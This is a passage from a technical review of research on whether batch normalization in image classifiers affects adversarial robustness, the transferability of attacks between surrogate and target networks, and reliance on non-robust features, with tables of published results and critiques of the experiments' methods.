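The averages combine 84 comparisons, each between a surrogate with BN and its unnormalized counterpart against one target under one attack. The unnormalized surrogate had the higher success rate in 83. The exception is DI-FGSM from ResNet50 to VGG19, which succeeded on 96.9% of images with BN in the surrogate and 95.8% without it. Both rates are so high that the difference means little.

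### How the gap depends on the attack

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, removing BN raised the attack success rate by 20 points under I-FGSM but only 7 under DI-FGSM. DI-FGSM already succeeded 89.4% of the time with BN, so it could have gained at most 10.6 points. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that BN matters less for better attacks.

Counting failures avoids this problem. Removing BN cut the failure rate from 30.9% to 11.3% under I-FGSM and from 10.6% to 3.6% under DI-FGSM, eliminating almost two thirds of the failures in both cases. The share was similar for TI-FGSM and a little over half for MI-FGSM. For VGG19, removing BN eliminated only about a quarter of the failures under each of the four attacks. On ImageNet, then, the benefit depends much more on the surrogate's architecture than on the attack.

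Removing BN can improve transfer as much as using a better attack. Plain I-FGSM on the VGG19 without BN succeeded slightly more often than any of its three variants did on the VGG19 with BN. The gains also partly add up, as MI-FGSM raised the success rate of the VGG19 without BN by another 10 points.

Architecture can matter as much as either. On the four targets included in the averages for both ImageNet surrogates, I-FGSM examples crafted on the ResNet50 with BN succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 55.9% for those crafted on the VGG19 without BN. Much of this gap comes from ResNet152, a close relative of ResNet50. Without that target, the rates are 62.6% and 58.5%. An attacker who can only download ready-made networks may therefore do at least as well with an ordinary ResNet50 as with a VGG without BN.

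Removing BN can also change how attacks rank, so a ranking based on surrogates with BN does not necessarily hold for other surrogates. On both CIFAR-10 surrogates, TI-FGSM was the least successful of the four attacks with BN and the most successful without it. However, the attacks differed by at most two points without BN, so the new order may not be reliable.

### How the gap depends on the target

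Inception-v3 was the hardest ImageNet target to fool, and with the ResNet50 surrogate it showed by far the largest gain from leaving out BN. I-FGSM fooled it 34.2% of the time when the surrogate had BN and 72.1% when it did not. For DI-FGSM, the rates were 59.8% and 90.3%. Inception-v3 accounts for most of DI-FGSM's average gain, since the average success rate on the other four targets rose only from 96.8% to just under 98%.

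The VGG19 surrogate shows no such pattern. Removing BN raised its I-FGSM success rate on Inception-v3 from 20.1% to 32.1%, a gain of 12 points, compared with 16 to 19 points on its other four targets. A hard target leaves more room for improvement, but removing BN does not necessarily produce a larger gain on it.

The CIFAR-10 targets divide more sharply. Unnormalized surrogates fooled five of the six targets at least 96.6% of the time under every attack. On the sixth, AlexNet, a much older design, success rates were between 40% and 53% without BN in the surrogate and between 25% and 34% with it. Averages over all six targets hide this difference.

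Most of these targets, including the ResNets, DenseNets, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3, contain BN in their standard form. If matching helps transfer, as the VGG test suggests, this choice of targets favoured the surrogates with BN, yet those without it still transferred better. The gain from removing BN might be larger against targets without normalization. AlexNet, which usually has no BN, doesn't clearly support that prediction, since the gains against it under I-FGSM, 11 and 17 points, were no larger than those against most other targets. But AlexNet differs from the other networks in much more than normalization, and Benz and colleagues did not test any target both with and without BN.

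*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) compares networks with and without batch normalization (BN), but only as targets. The researchers trained generators, networks that produce adversarial perturbations, against DenseNet and ResNet surrogates, then tried the perturbations on VGG networks with and without BN. The targets with BN were easier to fool, and the researchers conclude that BN makes a network more vulnerable.

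The VGG test shows why this result is inconclusive. DenseNets and ResNets normally contain BN, so the targets with BN also matched the surrogates. Galloway and colleagues found the same pattern with their BN surrogate, but with their unnormalized surrogate, the targets without BN were easier to fool. The generator experiment would also need an unnormalized surrogate to separate the effect of BN on a target's vulnerability from the effect of matching the surrogate.

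### The missing perturbation size

Neither the paper by Benz and colleagues nor its supplement states how much the transfer attacks could change an image. The attacks probably didn't use the 1/255 limit from the white-box tests, because their success rates are too high for such a small change. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran I-FGSM on a ResNet50 for ten steps with a limit of 16/255. The examples fooled MobileNetV2 33.6% of the time and Inception-v3 17.7% of the time. Benz and colleagues report roughly double those rates, 73.4% and 34.2%, for their ResNet50 with BN.

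Their attack must have differed in a way that favoured the attacker. It may have taken more steps, allowed larger changes or used different images, and the two groups' networks may also have differed. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even where the attacks and architectures share names.

The gap in transfer success between surrogates with and without batch normalization also depends on the perturbation size. Examples from both surrogates will mostly fail if the allowed change is tiny and mostly succeed if it is very large. The gap can be wide only between these extremes, so a gap of 20 points at one size may be 5 at another.

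Perturbation size may partly explain why the two papers disagree about the size of the effect. Against targets with BN, Galloway and colleagues found differences of 2 to 5 points with perturbations limited to about three brightness steps. Benz and colleagues found gains of 12 to 19 points for VGG19 under I-FGSM, against targets that mostly contain BN. The surrogates also differed in depth and the targets in architecture, so these differences could also contribute to the disagreement. Neither paper includes a graph of transfer success against perturbation size for both surrogates, which would show whether perturbation size matters.

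### Few surrogates, trained once

The 84 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only four pairs of surrogates. If one network in a pair happens to be an unusually good or bad surrogate, that affects the pair's results for every attack and every target. The VGG11s add a fifth pair. If BN made no difference, and each pair were equally likely to favour either network, the chance that all five would favour the one without BN would be 1 in 32. This is good evidence that an effect exists, but weaker evidence of its size.

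Chance differences between training runs can affect how well adversarial examples transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested two surrogates that had the same architecture, training algorithm and training data and differed only in their random weights. The researchers crafted 100 adversarial examples for each of 100 images on each surrogate and tried them on 100 targets. The success rates differed noticeably between the two surrogates. Benz and colleagues give no spread here either, so we can't tell from their figures how much of a gap comes from chance. Random variation is unlikely to produce gains of 15 to 20 points in several pairs, but it could easily account for the smaller differences.

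The VGG11s and both ImageNet VGG19s came from a public library that, as Galloway and colleagues note, did not publish its training settings, so the versions with and without BN may have been trained with different settings. Galloway and colleagues take the missing information as a sign that the result does not depend on particular settings. The ResNets are more informative on this point because Benz and colleagues trained them themselves. ResNet50 shows a larger gain than VGG19 under two of the four attacks when measured in percentage points, and under all four when measured by failures eliminated.

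### Unequal accuracy and slower training

The surrogates without BN were also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, by about five percentage points for ResNet50 and two for VGG19. Perhaps a less accurate network makes a better surrogate, in which case BN would affect transfer only by improving accuracy.

The comparison between architectures counts against the idea that low accuracy in itself makes adversarial examples transfer better. With BN, ResNet50 was more accurate than VGG19 on ordinary images, and its adversarial examples also transferred better.

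Removing BN could improve transfer partly because it slows training. Benz and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer better from a surrogate whose training stops early. Since BN speeds up training, a network without it may be at an earlier stage of learning than its normalized counterpart after the same number of epochs. An experimenter could test this explanation by saving both networks throughout training and comparing them at equal accuracy. If examples still transferred better from the unnormalized network, slow training could not be the whole explanation.

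Newer architectures without BN would allow a fairer comparison at the end of training too. Wang and colleagues trace the history of residual networks without normalization layers in their 2022 work on adversarial training. Early versions relied on careful initialization. SkipInit, for example, starts each block so that it passes its input through almost unchanged, which keeps signals and gradients at a reasonable size. These networks trained stably but were less accurate than good networks with BN. In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues matched the accuracy of good BN networks by standardizing each filter's weights instead of its activations. They then limited the size of the gradients during training, which let them use large batches and strong data augmentation.

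*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021), by the same group, reports ImageNet accuracy of 89.2% for one such network after training on a larger image dataset. When the researchers trained matched networks in this way, those without BN scored about one point higher than those with it. An attacker could therefore use a surrogate without BN and lose no accuracy. Benz and colleagues mention these networks but leave their transferability to later work.

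BN's regularizing effect, which the researchers note, would complicate such a test. BN helps a network avoid memorizing its training images, and networks without it tend to overfit ImageNet unless they are regularized another way. The two networks might therefore need different augmentation or other regularization to reach equal accuracy, and either could affect transfer. Training both networks with both sets of methods would show how much of the difference in transfer is due to BN.

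### Targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label and succeeds only if the target network gives that label. This is a stricter test of transfer than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts, because two networks may both misclassify an image but give different wrong labels. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows 300 steps for targeted attacks but only ten for untargeted ones.

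Neither Galloway and colleagues nor Benz and colleagues tested targeted transfer from paired surrogates, so extending their result to targeted attacks would be risky. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) examines how a surrogate's depth, training data and pretraining affect transfer. Combinations of these factors that significantly improved untargeted attacks almost never improved targeted ones. Adding layers did not consistently help or harm transfer. The researchers conclude that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error and depends heavily on the task.

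They did not study BN as a factor, so their result doesn't rule out that removing it would help a targeted attack. The generator experiment on VGG targets used targeted attacks, but it varied BN in the target model, not the surrogate. A direct test would need to compare surrogates with and without BN, and count an attack as successful only when the target model predicts the chosen label.

### Current surrogates and newer targets

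Current benchmarks still rely heavily on surrogates that contain BN. Wang and colleagues review more than a hundred transfer attacks and craft all examples on a ResNet50 unless an experiment requires otherwise. Using the same surrogate makes the comparison between attacks fair, but the comparison cannot show how BN affects transfer. If the earlier results hold, it also underestimates what an attacker could achieve with an unnormalized ResNet50.

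The targets have changed more, with the benchmark including four vision transformers alongside four convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. Simple attacks rarely transfer to them. The table gives success rates in percent for adversarial examples generated on the ResNet50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. GRA is one of the newer attacks in the review.

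| Attack | VGG16 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 46.3 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 70.9 |

A surrogate without BN has plenty of room to do better against these targets, unlike against the CIFAR-10 networks that unnormalized surrogates fooled almost every time. But the VGG results can't be used to predict how much better it would do, because most transformers use layer normalization and so match neither a surrogate with BN nor one without any normalization.

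Other recent work varies the surrogate without isolating the effect of BN. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. The first three normally contain BN. ViT-Tiny uses layer normalization, but it also differs from the others in almost every other respect, so a difference in transfer between ViT-Tiny and DenseNet121 would provide little evidence about normalization.

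Attackers can also combine several surrogates. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed group of four surrogates with a method that picks four at random for each iteration from a pool of 20 convolutional networks, including VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets. With the momentum attack and a limit of 16 brightness steps, random selection raised success from 54.7% to 77.3% on ViT and from 52.0% to 78.6% on Swin, so attacks from convolutional networks can work well against transformers. The list of surrogates does not specify whether the four VGGs had BN, although the VGG11 results suggest that this choice can matter a great deal.

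Diversity among surrogates may reduce the importance of BN in any one of them. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) recommends combining normally and adversarially trained networks first, and considering architecture second. It reports that the choice of architecture within each group mattered less, except that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, was especially useful when only a few surrogates could be used. ConvNeXt uses layer normalization instead of BN, but its other design changes could equally explain its success.

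No published test appears to compare surrogates with and without BN against transformer or ConvNeXt targets. The direct evidence for better transfer without BN is still the two studies from 2019 and 2020, and their newest target architecture dates from 2018.

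## Does batch normalization make a network rely on non-robust features?

A network with batch normalization (BN) learns some fragile but predictive patterns that the same network without BN does not learn in the same training time. Benz and colleagues showed this on training sets built for the purpose. It is less certain that such patterns explain the extra vulnerability of BN networks trained on ordinary images, because most of the other evidence measures something only loosely related to features.

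### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They take two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and rescale every feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive $\rho$, if

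$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

The average runs over images and their labels, and it is positive when the feature tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some positive $\gamma$, if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

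A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with $\gamma$ set to zero.

For example, label cats +1 and dogs −1, with equal numbers of each. One feature depends on the shape of the ears and another on a faint texture in the fur. Both features are either +1 or −1, and each matches the label for 90% of the cats and 90% of the dogs, so each has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose that an allowed perturbation can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1 but the texture feature by up to 3. Under attack, the ear feature's usefulness falls only to 0.7, so it is robust. The texture feature's usefulness falls to −2.2, so it now points to the wrong class.

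Whether a feature is robust depends on the allowed perturbation. The same feature can be robust at a limit of 1/255 and non-robust at 8/255.

Ordinary training favors a feature only for being useful, so it doesn't teach a network to use ears rather than texture. Adversarial training computes the loss after the worst perturbation, so relying on the texture raises the loss. Benz and colleagues claim that BN shifts a normally trained network further towards features like the texture.

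### Datasets that separate the two kinds of feature

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as a stand-in. To build a dataset of mainly robust features, they started with an adversarially trained ResNet50. Let $g(x)$ be the activations that its final linear layer receives. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, to solve

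$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

The resulting image $x_r$ takes the label of $x$. The features that the robust network uses fit that label. Other features left over from the random starting image are on average uncorrelated with it, so they don't help in training.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained ResNet50 in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

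| Training images | Training method | Ordinary images | $\ell_2$ limit 0.25 | $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Built with the robust network | ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Built with the normal network | ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images gave the network a fair amount of robustness, although much less than adversarial training did.

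The dataset of non-robust features uses small adversarial perturbations instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a class at random, used PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 to make a normally trained ResNet50 predict that class, and relabelled the image with that class. An image that still looks like a horse may now be labelled "ship". The visible content no longer predicts the labels, so a network can learn general patterns only from the perturbations. A network trained on these images scored 63.3% on ordinary test images, where guessing would score 10%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0%.

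A few robust features probably leak into this dataset. When Ilyas and colleagues crafted the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which should leave few non-robust features in them, a network trained on the resulting dataset still scored 25.2%. But the leak is too small to account for the 63.3% score.

### Learning from non-robust features alone

Benz and colleagues built their own versions of these datasets from a ResNet50, then trained ResNet18 networks with and without BN on them for 150 epochs. On the dataset of non-robust features, the network without BN stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The network with BN stayed there for about 25 epochs, then began to improve. The delay recurred with different random seeds.

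Benz and colleagues conclude that BN is essential for learning non-robust features. But a network can also fail to learn because its training settings do not suit it, and an unnormalized network may need different settings from one with BN. Benz and colleagues used the same settings for both networks. They took most of them from Ilyas and colleagues, who had chosen theirs by trying several learning rates, batch sizes and other options on ResNet50, which normally contains BN.

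The learning-rate schedule is a particular concern. Benz and colleagues divided the learning rate by 10 at epoch 50 and again at epoch 100. The network with BN was at chance level for half of the first 50 epochs. If the unnormalized network needed a little more than twice as long to start learning, the first cut came before it had learned anything and slowed its progress further.

Unnormalized networks sometimes fail in the same way on ordinary images. On their first attempt, Galloway and colleagues could not train VGG networks deeper than eight layers on SVHN without BN. On CIFAR-10, one of ten runs of an unnormalized 13-layer VGG never did better than chance, even on its training images, while the others trained normally. Their unnormalized perceptrons with 55 and 60 layers failed completely at the higher learning rate used for large batches, but trained successfully at a lower one. So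 an accuracy of 10% does not by itself show that a network cannot learn from a particular kind of feature. Repeating the learning-rate search for the unnormalized ResNet18 would be a simple check.

### When the features point to different labels

Another experiment by Benz and colleagues avoids this problem because the unnormalized network does learn. They took images of class $t+1$ from the robust dataset, perturbed them so that a normal network predicted class $t$, and labelled them $t$. Deer come directly after cats in CIFAR-10's numbering, so a training image might have the robust features of a deer, the non-robust features of a cat, and the label "cat".

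An ordinary photograph of a deer then shows which features a network has learned from, since its robust and non-robust features are both those of a deer. A network that learned from robust features has associated those of deer with the label "cat", so it classifies the photograph as "cat", while a network that learned from non-robust features classifies it as "deer".

With BN, the network learned the robust features first. Its agreement with them rose to around 80% within a few epochs and then fell sharply, while its agreement with the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without BN, the network learned the robust features and continued to rely on them until training ended. Benz and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they started from ordinary photographs instead of images from the robust dataset.

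This is the best evidence for their explanation. More than one set of features predicted the training labels, and the two networks learned different ones. But the unnormalized network may only have been slower to learn the non-robust features. Once it could predict most training labels from robust features, its loss and gradients were small, which left little pressure to learn others. A longer run, with learning rates chosen for each network, would show whether it eventually switches to non-robust features too.

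If BN lets a network use non-robust features that it otherwise could not, removing it gives a lasting benefit. If BN only helps the network learn those features sooner, an unnormalized network should lose its advantage as training continues.

### Whose non-robust features?

All these datasets came from a single ResNet50, so they hold the non-robust features that network used. Other networks may use different ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on adversarial examples crafted on one ResNet50 and found that some learned from them much better than others. The architectures that learned more were also fooled more often by the ResNet50's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues take this to mean that those architectures naturally learn non-robust features similar to the ResNet50's.

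By the same reasoning, the unnormalized ResNet18 may have failed because its non-robust features differ from those of a ResNet50, which normally contains BN. It could still rely heavily on non-robust features, which is plausible because white-box attacks still easily fool unnormalized networks on ImageNet. Training both versions of ResNet18 on a second dataset, built from an unnormalized ResNet50, would show whether the unnormalized network uses different non-robust features or relies on them less.

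The robust dataset also appears to contain some non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on their version of it and attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 42.2% at a perturbation limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network at the same 8/255 limit. They then extracted a new dataset from this network. The new images resembled those from a normally trained network, which suggests that non-robust features had reappeared.

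Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found little robustness in networks trained on a robust dataset when they tested them with AutoAttack. They separately question how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets by four methods, three of which learn from images without labels, and compared each result with the accuracy that the same method reaches on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust images kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, while those trained on the non-robust images kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts for one training method. The networks in the BN experiments all learned from labels, so this does not overturn those results, but it limits them to training with labels.

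Robust and non-robust features may not be separable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a cat's whiskers. Whiskers are reasonable evidence that an image shows a cat, but a small change to the image can erase or fake them. If most non-robust features are like this, a network that relies on them more is using finer details of the same source of information rather than switching to a different one.

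In the conflict experiment, then, the unnormalized network relied on the features in the ResNet50's robust images, which are probably a mixture of robust and non-robust ones. The two networks still differ, but "robust" and "non-robust" describe the difference only roughly.

### Measuring how quickly the gradient turns

Robust accuracy alone cannot show which features a network relies on, because a network can score poorly under attack either by relying on non-robust features or by having learned few useful features of any kind. Benz and colleagues wanted to isolate the reliance on non-robust features, so they chose a measure that does not depend on whether the network's predictions are correct.

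Their measure, local input gradient similarity (LIGS), compares the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy:

$$\text{LIGS}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|\;\|\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\|}\right].$$

The alteration $\nu$ is usually Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With two pixels, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

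Throughout normal training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with BN had a much lower LIGS than one without it, and LIGS fell in both as training went on. Benz and colleagues also found a lower LIGS with BN on ImageNet and when they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise or adversarial perturbations. LIGS stayed above 0.9 in networks trained on the robust dataset. When the network with BN was trained on the non-robust dataset, its LIGS dropped to a low value soon after it began to learn.

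Benz and colleagues also varied the network's width, depth and activation function, as well as the weight decay, learning rate and optimizer. Some of these changed LIGS early in training, but the final differences were small compared with the effect of BN.

They also used the measure to test whether BN lowers LIGS merely by making training more stable. Shortcut connections stabilize training too, but removing them made little difference to the final LIGS of a 20-layer or a 56-layer ResNet. Networks that used Fixup initialization instead of BN reached about the same ordinary accuracy but had a higher LIGS, which is evidence against the idea that the difference comes only from how well the networks trained.

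To check that LIGS is connected with robustness, Benz and colleagues added it to the training objective to favor a steadier gradient. Robust accuracy rose by a large margin and ordinary accuracy changed little. So a steadier gradient can make a network more robust, at least against the PGD attack they used.

### Why a steady gradient says little about features

Benz and colleagues define the robustness of a network's features as its LIGS. But the formula contains no features, and a simple case shows how far the two can come apart. Take a linear classifier for two classes, with score $s=w\cdot x$ and the logistic loss $L=\log(1+e^{-ys})$. Its gradient is

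$$\nabla_x L=-\,\frac{y}{1+e^{ys}}\;w.$$

For a given label, this gradient always points in the same direction, so LIGS is exactly 1 for any weights $w$. The classifier could rely entirely on the faint texture in the earlier example and its LIGS would still be 1.

Ilyas and colleagues also note that some real networks are less linear than others without being more robust, although an early theory blamed adversarial examples on linearity. Weight decay greatly improved the robustness of Galloway and colleagues' perceptrons but barely changed the final LIGS of Benz and colleagues' ResNets. These networks were very different, so the results don't conflict, but LIGS may not reflect everything that makes a network robust.

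A network can also gain robustness from a smoother loss while its features stay as fragile as before. Crawford and colleagues found this with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights shift slightly. Other researchers had suggested that the method makes networks learn more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues had to distinguish adversarial examples that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular network.

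The test uses four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If an adversarial example changes the average output of the four about as much as a change of class would, it has altered features that all such networks learn. If the average output hardly changes, the example is a bug.

On CIFAR-10, the method made a ResNet50 smoother, raised its accuracy under a 1/255 attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, and made bugs much rarer. But the features remained just as fragile. The average $\ell_\infty$ change needed to alter them was 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

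BN might instead add bugs by making the loss more uneven. Bugs are most common at the attack size that Benz and colleagues used. In the normally trained ResNet50, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples at 1/255 moved the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues did not compare networks with and without BN, but applying their test to matched pairs of such networks could settle the question.

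### Noise, fog and contrast

More evidence comes from images with ordinary corruptions, which are not chosen to fool the network. Galloway and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of 19 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. BN reduced accuracy most on the four types of noise. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels, first without BN and then with it. The WideResNet listed as without BN again uses Fixup and keeps one BN layer.

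| Noise | VGG8 | VGG13 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65.6 / 56.4 | 64.5 / 43.6 | 63.3 / 51.2 |
| Impulse | 58.8 / 51.2 | 63.3 / 49.7 | 66.7 / 56.0 |
| Shot | 71.0 / 65.4 | 70.9 / 56.8 | 71.7 / 63.0 |
| Speckle | 70.8 / 66.3 | 71.5 / 60.4 | 73.5 / 66.6 |

The network with BN did worse on every type of noise at every level, but over all 19 corruptions, BN raised the average error by only about two percentage points.

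On low-contrast images, BN lowered VGG8's accuracy by 4.4 points but raised the WideResNet's by 4.9. It also raised the WideResNet's accuracy by 2.8 points on images with added snow. Galloway and colleagues observe that noise destroys fine texture, while the corruptions on which BN helped the WideResNet seem to preserve it. They suggest that BN may strengthen these networks' known tendency to recognize objects by texture instead of shape.

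Benz and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG16. The network without BN was more accurate under noise than the network with BN, but less accurate under fog and low contrast. They explain this by comparing BN with adversarial training, which Nic Ford and colleagues had found to improve accuracy under noise and reduce it under fog and low contrast. If adversarially trained networks rely mainly on robust features, then noise must mostly damage non-robust features, while fog and low contrast damage robust ones. Adding BN has the opposite effects on accuracy, as expected if it increases reliance on non-robust features.

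The argument has several weak points. VGG8's loss under low contrast goes against it. On the fog and contrast tests, the network with BN may do better simply because it is more accurate to begin with. Galloway and colleagues explain some of their own results this way. Other researchers have argued that accuracy under noise and accuracy under attack are closely linked. If so, the noise results partly repeat the white-box results.

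The effect of noise is also different on ImageNet. When Galloway and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, top-five accuracy was higher with BN than without it for VGG16 (65.4% versus 60.7%) and VGG19 (68.8% versus 64.9%), and about the same for the two shallower VGGs. If noise mainly damages non-robust features, and BN makes a network rely on them more, BN should have made the two deeper networks less accurate under noise as well as under attack.

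So the corruption tests support the feature explanation on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. A frequency-based description, which Benz and colleagues also discuss, fits the results just as well. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and low contrast disturb broad patterns of light and dark. A network with BN may depend more on fine detail, whether or not that detail is non-robust in the formal sense.

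### Features that other networks recognize

Benz and colleagues also extracted images from each of several VGG16 networks, using the same procedure as for the robust dataset. They started with a picture from a different class than the image $x$ and changed it, with no limit on the size of the change, until its activations in the source network matched those of $x$. They then measured how often the other networks gave the new picture the label of $x$.

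The networks used BN, instance, layer or group normalization, or no normalization. The table compares, in percentages, images extracted from the unnormalized network with those from the network with BN, using the three networks tested on both sets.

| Network judging the images | Normal training: from unnormalized / from BN | Adversarial training: from unnormalized / from BN |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalization | 66.1 / 50.4 | 75.8 / 78.8 |
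| Layer normalization | 79.4 / 59.4 | 82.9 / 84.5 |
| Group normalization | 73.3 / 54.4 | 80.7 / 83.7 |

Other networks recognized images from the unnormalized network more often than images from any other normally trained network, and 16 to 20 percentage points more often than images from the network with BN. The network with BN recognized 75.3% of the images from the unnormalized network, while the unnormalized network recognized only 45.6% of the images from the network with BN.

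Benz and colleagues reason that robust features transfer between networks better than non-robust ones, so the network without BN must have more robust features. Among the adversarially trained networks, however, adversarial images from the one with BN transferred slightly better. This fits their explanation, because if adversarial training has already removed the non-robust features, BN should no longer reduce transferability.

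But other results from the same adversarially trained networks do not fit this explanation. The other networks recognized only 58% to 64% of the images extracted from the network with instance normalization, compared with 79% to 85% of those extracted from the network with BN. Adversarial training should have removed the non-robust features from all these networks, yet the gap is as large as the one Benz and colleagues attribute to non-robust features under normal training, so the test must also depend on something else.

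One possible cause is the size of the change to each picture. The procedure sets no limit on it, and a network that is hard to fool requires larger changes before its activations match. A large change is more likely than a small one to affect other networks, whatever features it contains. Another possible cause is that the procedure takes 1,000 gradient steps through the source network, which probably work better when the gradient changes direction slowly, as it does without BN. Measuring how much each picture changed would help to separate these causes.

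### Batch normalization in adversarial training

If BN does harm by making a network rely more on non-robust features, and adversarial training prevents a network from using those features, then BN should make little difference to an adversarially trained network.

Benz and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18 trained only on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. BN had no visible effect on the network's robust accuracy, and LIGS stayed close to 1 with or without BN. Networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images behave differently, for reasons that involve their batch statistics.

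The result is consistent with this explanation, but also with two others. Awais and colleagues argue that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between attacked images and the running statistics. If so, BN should do little harm in a network trained only on attacked images, because its stored statistics match those images. The same is true if BN's damage comes from a loss that curves too sharply, because adversarial training smooths the loss in both networks.

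Walter and colleagues examined the internals of the normally trained ResNet-20 in which they retrained only the BN layers on adversarial images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, calculated from the paper's error rates. The attack was AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, run on the first 1,000 test images.

| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.9 | 0.2 |
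| Normal training, then BN layers retrained on adversarial images | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| Random filters, only BN layers trained on adversarial images | 56.7 | 2.0 |
| Full adversarial training | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Retraining the BN layers brought the network more than two thirds of the way to the robustness of full adversarial training, but greatly reduced its accuracy on clean inputs. The same method produced almost no robustness when the filters were random, so the robustness depended on what the filters had learned during normal training.

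Both parts of the BN layer had to change. Updating only the running statistics left the network with less than 1% accuracy under attack. Training only the scale and shift gave 14.7% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 22.9%.

Walter and colleagues conclude that the retrained layers switch off some of the fragile features. They cite a drop of 0.177 in the average of $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$, the number by which each layer multiplies a channel. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the multipliers can be negative. A channel is off when its multiplier is near zero, but a lower average can also mean that some multipliers became more negative.

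Whatever the mechanism, a normally trained network with BN evidently has filters that can support moderate robustness, but its ordinary BN settings make poor use of them. This fits the wording of Benz and colleagues' claim that BN changes how much a network relies on each kind of feature. But Walter and colleagues did not test an unnormalized network, so they could not show that BN was the cause. One test would be to freeze the filters of a normally trained unnormalized network, train a scale and shift for each channel on adversarial images, and see whether it gains as much robustness.

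## Why would reliance on non-robust features make attacks transfer less?

An attack changes whatever the surrogate is most sensitive to. If that is a fine detail that other networks ignore, the attack can fool the surrogate without affecting them. Benz and colleagues use this to explain why attacks transfer less well from surrogates with batch normalization (BN). Their explanation fits most experiments on other kinds of surrogate, but so does the rival explanation that attacks transfer better when the surrogate's loss is smooth.

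### From features to transfer

Benz and colleagues argue that adversarial examples crafted on a network with BN should transfer less because BN makes the network rely more on non-robust features. In their account, an attack on a surrogate that relies on robust features, such as the shape of an ear, has to change those features to fool it. Most networks trained on similar images also use them, so the change tends to fool other networks too. If the surrogate also relies on non-robust features, the attack can succeed by altering fragile details without changing the ear's shape.

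The weakest step in the argument is the claim that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. Benz and colleagues take this claim from work on transfer learning, which means reusing a trained network for a new task. Adversarially trained networks are better suited to such reuse, and they conjectured that these networks would also make better surrogates. But reusing a network is different from fooling another one, so the conjecture needs separate evidence.

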